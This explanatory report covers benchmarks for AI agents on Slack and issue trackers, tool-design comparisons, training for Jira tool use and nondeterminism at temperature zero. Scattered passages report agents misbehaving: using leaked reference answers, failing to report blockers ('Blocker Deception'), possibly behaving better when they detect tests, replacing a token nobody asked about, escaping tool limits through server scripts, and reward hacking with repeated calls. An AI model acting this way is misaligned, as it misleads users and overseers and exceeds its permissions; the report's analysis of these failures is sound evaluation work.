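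To avoid publishing anyone's private messages, the researchers created a new Slack workspace in which people led real research projects and AI agents acted as their assistants. The workspace has 15 channels, about 3,000 messages, and links to 14 GitHub repositories and nine Google Docs. People wrote about 35% of the messages and heavily rewrote another 35%.

The benchmark has 140 questions of four kinds:

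- 58 ask for a specific piece of information, such as a person's remaining tasks on a project.
- 48 have no answer within the limits of the question, often because they assume something false. The agent has to recognise this and explain why.
- 14 ask for a summary, such as one person's contributions to several projects.
- 20 ask who fits a description, such as a team member who takes credit for someone else's work.

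Li and colleagues tested 33 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Three researchers who had not worked on the benchmark also answered the questions, with AI tools if they wished. The table gives some of the results, in percent:

| Model and harness | Search | Unanswerable | Summary | Description | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
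| People | 91 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Antigravity | 70.7 | 90.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 80.3 |
| Muse Wonder, Muse Code | 81.0 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 67.8 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 71.8 | 75.0 | 70.4 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 62.1 | 54.2 | 65.7 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 52.9 | 20.8 | 51.4 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
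| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | 42.5 | 1.4 | 27.3 | 53.3 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Terminus-2 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 16.6 | 6.7 | 12.8 |

Gemini 4 Argon's average is within the margin of error for people (77% to 92%). People were still clearly better at finding specific information, which is the skill an agent on an issue tracker needs most.

Newer models have improved most on unanswerable questions. With the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.8% on them and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75.0%. Gemini 3 Flash, which never asked a question in Gulati and colleagues' test, got almost none of them right.

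When a question contained a false assumption, OpenAI's models often answered it directly and corrected the assumption only at the end. For example, when asked whether the team had solved a problem with a service called OpenRouter, GPT-6.1 Sol began with "Yes" and said that a workaround had succeeded, then ended by noting that this answer concerned a different problem, with Grok. GPT-6 Astra answered this way on 25% of the unanswerable questions and Claude Opus 5.5 on 8%. A careful reader might catch the correction in a chat, but an agent that can edit the tracker might already have changed the wrong issue.

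Agents also treated plans as evidence that someone had done the work. For example, when a team had discussed a section of a paper but never written it, an agent might use nearby files to describe what the section contained. An agent that made this mistake in a tracker could mark unfinished work as done.

### A search that took 93 steps

One question in SlackBench asks for the title of a paper that Marcus, a team member, mentioned in a project's channel while talking to Andy and Brandon. At step 20, the agent found the message, in which Marcus wrote "reading the EM paper rn, will get results later". "EM" stands for emergent misalignment, and the paper is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Its full title appears in another project's channel.

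The agent didn't work out what "EM" meant. Its searches for "EchoMimic" and "Effective Multilingual paper" returned nothing. It loaded the history of one channel 17 times, in whole or in part, and searched for "EM paper" three times. It twice opened the channel with the full title but didn't recognise the answer. At step 93 it gave the title of a different paper that people had discussed near Marcus's message.

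This is the same problem as finding a Jira component from a user's description, except that Slack has no stored list of papers. The agent had to connect an abbreviation in one channel with a title in another. More searching did not help, because the agent kept returning to the first channel.

### How replicas differ from live software

Testing an agent on a company's own tracker would be risky, and testers would have to restore the records after every attempt. Agent-Diff avoids both problems by starting each attempt with a fresh copy of the same records. Nobody else can edit that copy, so the agent must have made any changes found at the end.

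A replica needs to match the real service only on the requests the tasks use. Pysklo and colleagues covered 108 kinds of request, including 19 for Linear. They sent identical requests to the real services and the replicas and compared the structure of the replies, including field names, data types and error codes. They also had a language model send faulty requests to the real services to discover errors missing from the documentation. Because the comparison was of structure, a replica could pass these checks and still return different issues for the same search.

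Li and colleagues measured how much imitation tools can affect scores, at least for searching. They gave four agents a subset of the questions twice, once with Slack tools the researchers had written and once with Slack's official ones. The agents scored at least as high with the official tools in all eight comparisons, and about five points higher on average. The researchers suggest that the models may have been more familiar with the official tools from training.

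A live tracker also has conditions that neither benchmark reproduces fully:

- **Permissions.** Reviewers checked that the agent had every permission its Agent-Diff task required, so the tasks do not show what an agent does when a service refuses a change. Too much access can also cause trouble. While developing SlackBench, Li and colleagues gave agents access to a private GitHub repository that held the reference answers, and a few agents found and used them.
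- **Rate limits.** Services restrict how many requests a program can send in a given time. The Agent-Diff paper describes replicas that can return rate-limit errors, but the project's own page, agent-diff-bench's *Agent Diff*, advertises "no rate limits". Agents waited and retried in only 0.3% of the runs analysed for recovery strategies, so limits can hardly have affected the results. In real use, a limit could stop an agent after 30 of 50 edits and leave the tracker half changed.
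- **Other users.** A colleague may edit an issue after the agent reads it and before the agent saves its own change. If the agent then sends back the old list of labels, it erases the colleague's new one. No one else is working in an Agent-Diff replica, so this can't happen there.
- **Notifications.** Pysklo and colleagues leave these out because the agent never sees them. But a person who receives an email about a wrong assignment may start work, and restoring the record does not take the email back.

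Agent-Diff can show whether an agent carries out a request without making unintended changes, but it gives little idea of how much damage a mistake would do in a busy tracker.

### When agents leave out what went wrong

Comparing records does not measure what the agent tells the user. The agent that left the "Old Courier Shifts" calendar in place would have scored the same 87.5% if it had told the user the calendar was still there, but the user would then have known to delete it.

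In OpenAI's own tests on simulated workplace tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions. A company that builds a Jira agent on the same models would not get those instructions automatically and may need to write its own.

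OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the two models, has a section called "Blocker Deception". The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool among its tests of whether the model deceives users.

An agent can also make a wrong change when it doesn't report an obstacle. In one Box task, Kimi K2 could not download a file because its command did not follow a redirect to the file's actual location. After 15 steps of failed workarounds, it renamed a folder using placeholder data. It would have done less harm by stopping and telling the user that it couldn't read the file.

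Simulated workplaces may also make agents look more careful than they are. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than its predecessor did. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, some of the drop in improper actions may not carry over to a real tracker.

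## Named tools, terminals and training for tool use

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of tasks in ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage IT requests. The model completed 11.5% of the tasks with 83 ready-made tools and 72.6% with a single tool that could send ServiceNow any request. Since the model and the tasks stayed the same, most of the failures in the first test came from the tools. The researchers work for the company that makes ServiceNow.

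Other failures come from the model. To tell the two apart, it helps to look at how a single tool call can go wrong.

### Four errors in one Jira request

Suppose a user asks an agent to create a sub-task called "Write Release Notes" under issue ABC-123 and assign it to admin123. (A sub-task is an issue that belongs to a larger one, its parent.) The example comes from Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, a study of training agents to use Atlassian's software. The agent has tools for reading and creating Jira issues, and for reading and creating pages in Confluence, where teams keep documents. It should first read ABC-123 to check that the issue exists, then make this call:

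```
{
  "name": "create_issue",
  "arguments": {
    "fields": {
      "summary": "Write Release Notes",
      "parent": {"key": "ABC-123"},
      "assignee": {"accountId": "admin123"},
      "issuetype": {"id": "10003"},
      "project": {"key": "ABC"}
    }
  }
}
```

The number 10003 stands for the sub-task issue type. The agent could make four kinds of error in this call. The last column shows whether software would catch each one by checking the call against the tool's schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts.

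| Error | Example | Caught by a schema check? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent calls `create_page` and makes a Confluence page called "Write Release Notes" | No |
| Malformed arguments | `"parent": "ABC-123"`, without the inner `key` | Yes |
| Well-formed but wrong arguments | `"parent": {"key": "ABC-132"}` | No |
| Wrong order | The agent creates the sub-task before reading ABC-123 | No |

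The check compares one call with one definition, without considering what the user asked for or which calls came earlier. If ABC-132 exists, Jira will accept the third call too, and the sub-task will end up under somebody else's issue. Searching for the wrong component is the same kind of error.

Published classifications use similar categories. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) separates the first three errors, and *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) has a category for agents that change a record before doing a required lookup.

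### Ready-made tools against a terminal

Bechard and colleagues compared three kinds of agent on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab (where developers store code and track issues) and ERPNext (which handles accounts, stock and sales). The first called tools from widely used open-source MCP servers, one for each program, which the researchers did not modify. It had 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext. The second clicked through each program's website in a browser. The third typed commands in a terminal, mostly to send requests straight to the program's API, and could also save files.

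After each task, a program checked the records, or the agent's answer if the task was to find something. The table gives the average success rate and cost per task for four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Program | Named tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (330 tasks) | 15.1%, $0.42 | 70.4%, $2.48 | 77.1%, $0.76 |
| GitLab (192 tasks) | 47.2%, $0.48 | 82.7%, $0.53 | 77.0%, $0.24 |
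| ERPNext (207 tasks) | 62.5%, $0.15 | 70.3%, $2.94 | 72.1%, $0.38 |
| All tasks | 37.0%, $0.36 | 73.6%, $2.10 | 75.6%, $0.52 |

The terminal agent was about as accurate as the browser agent at a quarter of the cost, and twice as accurate as the agent with named tools. The named-tool agent cost the least per attempt on average, but most of its attempts failed. Per completed task, it cost at least twice as much as the terminal agent for three of the models and about the same for Opus.

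Named tools worked best on ERPNext, which had the fewest. Its seven tools are general and can create, read or update any type of record. ServiceNow's 83 tools are narrow and leave gaps. An agent that had to order an iPad Pro found it in the company catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket and failed the task. The failure came from a gap in the tools, though it looks like the model chose the wrong tool. The terminal agent sent malformed requests and tried addresses that did not exist, then corrected itself and placed the order.

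Gaps like this affected 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. When Bechard and colleagues counted only the 444 tasks for which every agent had some suitable tool, average success with named tools rose from 37.0% to 57.1%. The terminal agent scored 76.3% on the same tasks, so missing tools account for about half of the difference between named tools and the terminal.

Much of the other half seems to come from tools that accept too few arguments. A tool for reporting an IT problem may accept a handful of fields even though the API behind it accepts dozens. On tasks that involved filling in a ServiceNow form, agents with named tools succeeded 2% of the time and terminal agents 89%.

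### One general tool

To test this explanation, the researchers gave two of the models a single tool, `api_call`, which could send any request to the program. These agents could not run commands or save files. The table gives their results on all 729 tasks:

| Model | Named tools | Terminal | One general tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |

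The single tool did as well as the terminal for much less money. A terminal may be enough, as the paper's title states, but the agents did not need one for these tasks. They needed access to the whole API, which an MCP server could also provide.

Bechard and colleagues argue that a terminal would be more useful for larger jobs. A script can update dozens of issues in one step, while an agent with `api_call` needs a separate step for each. Most of their tasks were too small to test this.

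For Jira, the result probably matters more for changing issues than for finding them, because Atlassian's search tool already accepts any JQL query. A tool for creating or editing issues is more likely to leave out a field that someone needs.

The format of a tool can affect a model's performance even when the available actions are the same. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compared offering the same actions as MCP-style tools and as typed commands. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with tools and 56.7 with commands. In a simulated online shop, it did slightly better with tools, scoring 64.4 against 59.5. The better format also varied between models, so a company would have to test both with its own model and tasks.

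### Why keep named tools?

A terminal agent can do anything its account permits, including things nobody asked for. In one GitLab task, agents only had to retrieve the token (a kind of password) for a news feed. Agents built on three of the four models tried to replace the token, which would normally stop the user's existing feed links from working.

Agents rarely tried to change anything on tasks that only asked for information. Terminal agents did so in 9 of 465 runs and agents with named tools in 2 of 466. Unlike Agent-Diff's scores, however, the success rates do not reflect unwanted changes. For example, one terminal agent created two records where the task asked for one, and still passed.

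*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) prefers named tools for security and governance, mainly because they limit an agent to the operations on a list. A company can leave out the tool for deleting issues, for example. Named calls are also easier to audit, since a log entry for `create_issue` with its fields is much clearer than a script.

Named tools limit an agent less than they appear to if one of them is powerful. In 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent needed data that none of its named tools could fetch, so it used one of them to create a script that ran on the server. Such a script can do anything the agent's account allows, and it would be harder to audit than the direct request it replaced.

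Bechard and colleagues conclude that it is better to set limits through the account's permissions. An agent that only searches Jira could have a read-only account, which would prevent changes through any interface. They also suggest keeping the password in a separate program that adds it to approved requests, so that the agent never has it. They did not test these safeguards, and none of their tasks involved an attacker.

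Weaker models may benefit more from named tools, which save them from working out how to write each request. Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the much smaller Qwen-3.6-27B reduced success by 23.0 points with a terminal but only 5.2 points with named tools. The small model still completed more tasks with the terminal (54.5%) than with named tools (31.9%).

### What separates strong models from weak ones

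When the right tools are available, strong and weak models differ least in how often the arguments in their tool calls are well formed. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 104 tasks with 28 live MCP servers covering subjects such as finance and medical research. The requests did not name the tools, and each task came with ten irrelevant servers, which added more than 100 tools to choose from.

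A program checked every call against its schema. A language model, o4-mini, rated the agents' choice of tools, their argument values and whether they made dependent calls in the right order. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Arguments match the schema | Choice of tools | Argument values | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
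| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| o3 | 99.9% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are one percentage point apart on well-formed arguments, but GPT-5 is well ahead on the other three measures. Every model in the table has its lowest rating on order. GPT-5 still made about one malformed call in every two tasks, because it averaged 79 calls per task with an error rate of 0.7%.

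The ratings are less reliable than the schema check. An OpenAI model wrote the tasks and rated the results, and OpenAI's models took the top three places overall. Their ranking could reflect skill, bias or both. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, but *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which arguments of the wrong type were less common than errors of meaning and planning.

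### Strict schemas and forced calls

Developers can now rule out most malformed arguments. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking tool needs the number of passengers as a whole number. A model might supply the word "two" or the text "2", but with the strict setting it always supplies the number 2. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the setting works by constrained decoding. As the model writes a call, software blocks any token that would break the schema.

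The model could still book two seats for a family of three. The schema also has to be detailed enough to rule out malformed calls. For the Jira call above, it would have to specify that `parent` contains a `key`, because a schema that described `fields` only as a set of named values would allow the malformed version.

A separate setting used to let developers force Claude to call a tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the system writes the start of the model's reply, so the model calls the tool without explaining first. Forcing a call is incompatible with thinking, in which the model reasons before it replies. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, all released in September 2026, return an error if a request tries to force a call. For Opus 5.5, the notes recommend letting the model choose whether to call a tool and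 using strict schemas for the calls it makes.

Strict schemas do not fully replace forced calls, because they control the form of a call but not whether the model makes it. A developer can instruct an agent to look up component names before searching Jira, but the agent may not comply. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), agents with MCP tools attached used them exclusively in only six of 21 runs. Having the application do the lookup and give the results to the model would be safer.

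### Training a small model on Atlassian tasks

Vissa and colleagues tried to correct tool errors by training a model in a replica of Jira and Confluence. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts each task several times and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

There were five scenarios. The table gives the average reward, from 0 to 1, for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, before and after training:

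| Scenario | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Jira sub-task | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Create a Confluence page | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Label a Confluence page | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Create a sub-task and a page | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Change a Jira issue's status | 1.00 | Not trained |

For the fourth scenario, the reward is:

$$r = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 0.10\,a + o + b - p)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the number of correct arguments, out of nine. The order term $o$ gives up to 0.30 for reading the parent before creating anything and checking the result afterwards. The agent gets a bonus $b$ of 0.15 for completing both halves of the task. The penalties $p$ include 0.25 for a missing or invalid creation, 0.15 for a duplicate or an invented tool, and 0.05 for each call after the sixth.

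In one attempt early in training, the model read the parent issue and the parent page, then stopped without creating either item, and scored 0. In another, it used the malformed `parent` from the table of errors, kept retrying with other wrong arguments and never created a valid sub-task. That attempt still scored 0.52 because much of the rest was right. In a later attempt, the model read both parents and created each item once, with the correct arguments.

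The positive parts of the score add up to 1.35, but the program caps the total at 1. An agent could therefore get three arguments wrong and still score 1.00, as long as its calls counted as valid.

The reward for changing a status was worse because it gave 0.25 for each tool call and did not penalise extra ones, so any four calls could earn a full score. In one attempt, the model called the status tool nine times and scored 1.00. Vissa and colleagues trained an even smaller model on this scenario, but they exclude it from their main results because of this fault.

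The larger problem is that each scenario had only 6 to 12 prompts, which the researchers wrote themselves, and they tested the model on the same prompts they had used to train it. The sub-task scenario had two parent issues and three users. The model may have learned the answers to these prompts without getting better at using Jira in general.

New prompts would have made the test fairer, but 12 prompts would still be very few. An agent that fails 22% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of passing all 12. With six prompts, an agent that fails 39% of the time has about the same chance of passing them all. Vissa and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and plan a test with new prompts.

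They also did not test remedies that need no training, such as a detailed strict schema, which would have prevented the malformed `parent`. Training may even teach a model to memorize values it should look up, such as the number 10003 for sub-tasks, which can differ between Jira instances.

Written notes are another option. Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent save notes as it worked through the ServiceNow tasks. The notes mostly covered field names, valid values and common pitfalls. The agent's success rate rose by 3.4 points and its cost per task fell by 44%. The researchers ran the tasks only once, in a fixed order, so these gains are rough estimates. But people can read and correct a file of notes, which they can't do with what a model has learned in training.

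### How failures unfold

Many failures begin before the agent changes anything. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) analysed traces, records of every call an agent makes and every result it receives. Their 656 cases cover six fields, including customer service, healthcare and engineering.

In 86 cases, the model only had to judge whether a proposed action was justified. Claude Opus 5 got 97.7% of these right and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.5%. In another 131 cases, the agent had to investigate and then make one change. The same models, running in their makers' own coding agents, scored 60.3% and 52.7%. The two sets contain different cases, so the comparison is only approximate.

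To pass, an agent had to establish every relevant fact before it acted. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, it had to confirm that this charge was the duplicate and that the company's rules allowed a refund. Looking up a different charge for the same amount didn't count. An agent that skipped the check but refunded the right charge still failed, so the failure rates overstate how often the result would have been wrong.

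Agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had all the facts. Once they had the facts, they usually made a single change correctly. When a task required several changes, they also had other problems, such as leaving steps unfinished. In Jira, for example, an agent might close an issue as a duplicate after reading only the two titles. The tool call would be well formed and the decision might be right, but the agent would have no good evidence for it.

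Errors that the software reports seem to do less harm. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), agents recovered after about 90% of tool errors in a general sample of runs. Bechard and colleagues found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed ServiceNow tasks.

A mistake that goes unreported can lead to others. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines 310 traces of agents investigating faults in IT systems. Failed runs by GPT-OSS-120B contained an average of 5.3 different kinds of failure, often after a small reasoning error near the start. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6, and typically failed because it declared success without checking properly. The researchers recommend that a separate program require evidence before an agent can finish. An application connected to Jira could require evidence earlier, by refusing to close a duplicate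 until the agent has opened both issues.

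## Why temperature zero does not fix the output

Murali and colleagues ran each Jira request once, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. This setting greatly reduces variation, but a second run could still produce different output because rounding errors can change the text and the tracker that the agent searches also changes.

### What the setting does

To choose the next token, a language model first calculates a score for every token it could write. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the standard formula. For $N$ possible tokens with scores $y_1$ to $y_N$, the probability of token $i$ at temperature $T$ is:

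$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is turning "crash issues" into JQL and has to choose between the fields `summary` and `description`, where `summary` scores 5.0, `description` scores 4.9 and all other tokens score much lower.

| Temperature | `summary` | `description` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

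The first probability divided by the second is $e^{0.1/T}$, which grows without limit as $T$ approaches 0. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same scores always produce the same text. But a tiny difference in scores can change which token the model picks. If an error in the calculation raised the score of `description` just above that of `summary`, the model would search the `description` field instead.

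### How rounding changes the scores

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

BF16, a 16-bit format that is common for running language models, can store 1 and 1.0078125 but nothing in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use it to add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

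- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

With FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps more digits, both orders give the same total. FP32 has rounding errors too, but they are much smaller.

A large model performs billions of additions for each token. The rounding errors are usually too small to matter because the best token is well ahead of the rest, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model answered the same question twice and reached the same point in its text. The first time, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. The second time, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word.

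The model then continues from different text, so everything after that word can change too.

### Why the order of addition changes

A busy server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, to make better use of its GPUs (the chips that run the model). Each GPU has many cores working in parallel. If the batch is large enough, every core can have a whole list of numbers to add. Otherwise some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each list between several cores and then combine the partial totals, which changes the order of the additions.

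The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at three in the morning. The difference depends only on how much work the server is doing, not on the text of other people's requests.

This explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab. The company disputes a more common explanation that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the software adds up their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues, for example, attribute the order to the scheduling of parallel threads.

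Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. According to the company, the calculations that produce a model's text don't normally depend on which core finishes first. A server that received the same set of requests would return the same answers, but users can't control what others send. Yuan and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they changed the batch size and the hardware between runs rather than repeating the same calculation.

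Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a reader would hardly notice the difference. But a Jira query that searches `description` instead of `summary` could return a completely different list of issues.

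### A remedy and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by replacing some GPU programs with batch-invariant versions, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size.

The hardest part to replace was attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, then use a different number when the server is busier. The replacement fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. The same tokens always fall into the same piece, so the order of addition never changes.

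With the new programs, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the programs were slower. In a separate test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the ordinary software took 26 seconds and the batch-invariant version took 55. A better attention program reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the ordinary software took. The company had made little effort to optimise the new programs, so they could become faster.

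LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, open-source software for running language models. A company could therefore use it for a Jira agent if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but not if it pays for access to Claude or GPT, because the provider chooses the software. Even on its own servers, the company would need to keep the same type of GPU and software versions, since changing either can alter the results.

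### Text, answers and accuracy

Outputs can differ in wording and still give the same answer. Atil and colleagues gave five models from 2024 or earlier eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature 0. They also fixed the seed, the number software uses to generate its random choices.

Accuracy varied by up to 15% between the ten runs. These are the results for GPT-4o on four of the subjects, when the prompt included some worked examples:

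| Subject | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

On logical deduction, the model usually changed its wording between runs but almost never its answer. On college mathematics, it got 44 of the 100 questions right in every run and another 44 right in some runs but not others. A single run would not show which questions the model could answer reliably.

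Atil and colleagues could only guess why output varied at temperature zero, because the models ran on other companies' servers. They suspected the methods providers use to process many requests efficiently. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without those methods, its output was the same every time. This fits the explanation Thinking Machines Lab published a year later.

Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware and batch size affect the accuracy of four small models at temperature 0. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500 problems.

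| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which is the figure in the top left. This is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst runs must have been larger. It is also an extreme case, and with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, nine points is fewer than three problems.

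On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, although its text diverged on more than 90% of the problems. Many of the different texts must have reached the same answer, and when answers changed, gains on some problems could cancel out losses on others. Accuracy can therefore stay stable while many individual answers change, which matters to a Jira user asking a single question.

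The two DeepSeek models vary more because they are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A longer text has more places where two tokens can be nearly tied. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, a 40-token query would stay the same 99.6% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of thought would stay the same only 37% of the time. The real chance differs greatly from one token to the next, so these figures only illustrate the effect of length.

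Using FP32 throughout removed almost all the variation, but it takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues also designed LayerCast, which stores the model in BF16 and converts each part to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged. Their tests covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, much smaller than those in most Jira experiments.

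### When temperature 0 is close enough

Yuan and colleagues describe a single run at temperature 0 as one of the two usual ways to test a model. Researchers who use it assume that a second run would give the same result, which is often nearly true for short answers.

Atil and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more stable for all five models. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the two models that don't write long chains of thought varied by less than two points, even on AIME'24. Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers about Feynman were all identical in their first 100 tokens.

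A Jira query is usually a few dozen tokens long, and differences that do not change its result, such as clause order, do not affect execution accuracy. If a model writes one query per request at temperature 0 without reasoning first, its total score on 1,000 requests would therefore probably change little from one run to the next.

An agent is likely to be less stable. It may reason before each tool call, and the result of one call becomes part of the input for the next. If it changes one word in its first search, it may receive a different list of issues and make different tool calls after that.

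### The setting is disappearing

Many of the newest models no longer let developers choose a temperature.

| Models | What happens to a request for temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | It fails with an error |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | These models do not support the setting |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | It works only with reasoning switched off |
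| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash | The service ignores the setting |

The first row comes from Anthropic's release notes, which also warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. In August 2026 Anthropic removed temperature from the Python software that developers use to call its models. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the setting.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature parameter from any request that uses reasoning. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they cannot run at temperature 0. Moonshot AI has fixed the temperature of Kimi K2.6.

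Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the model ignores any custom value, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* recommends controlling "determinism" with the amount of reasoning and a response schema. A schema can't replace temperature. It can require the model to return a JQL query in a particular format, but `summary ~ "crash"` and `description ~ "crash"` would both satisfy it.

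For researchers, an ignored setting is worse than an error, because an error stops the test, while an ignored setting could lead a paper to report temperature 0 for a model that never used it. Whether the service returns an error or ignores the setting can depend on where a developer buys access. Anthropic's service rejects the setting for Claude Sonnet 5, while OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, ignores it.

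The problem probably affected the Jira experiments too. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default temperature of 1. GPT-5 Mini was one of the nine models Murali and colleagues tested, so it may have run at 1 while GPT-4o ran at 0. In the invented example above, a model at temperature 1 would choose `description` almost half the time.

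Fixing the seed makes the random draws repeatable, but rounding can still change the probabilities. Google describes its seed setting as a "best effort" that does not guarantee the same output.

The model behind a name can also change, so a developer could send the same request as before and get an answer from a different model. When Google shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, it redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October it redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. That same month, OpenAI updated the model behind its `chat-latest` name.

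This makes the Jira experiments harder to repeat. The nine models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement on November 30, 2026. Anyone checking the results may have to use models that can't run at temperature 0, or different models altogether.

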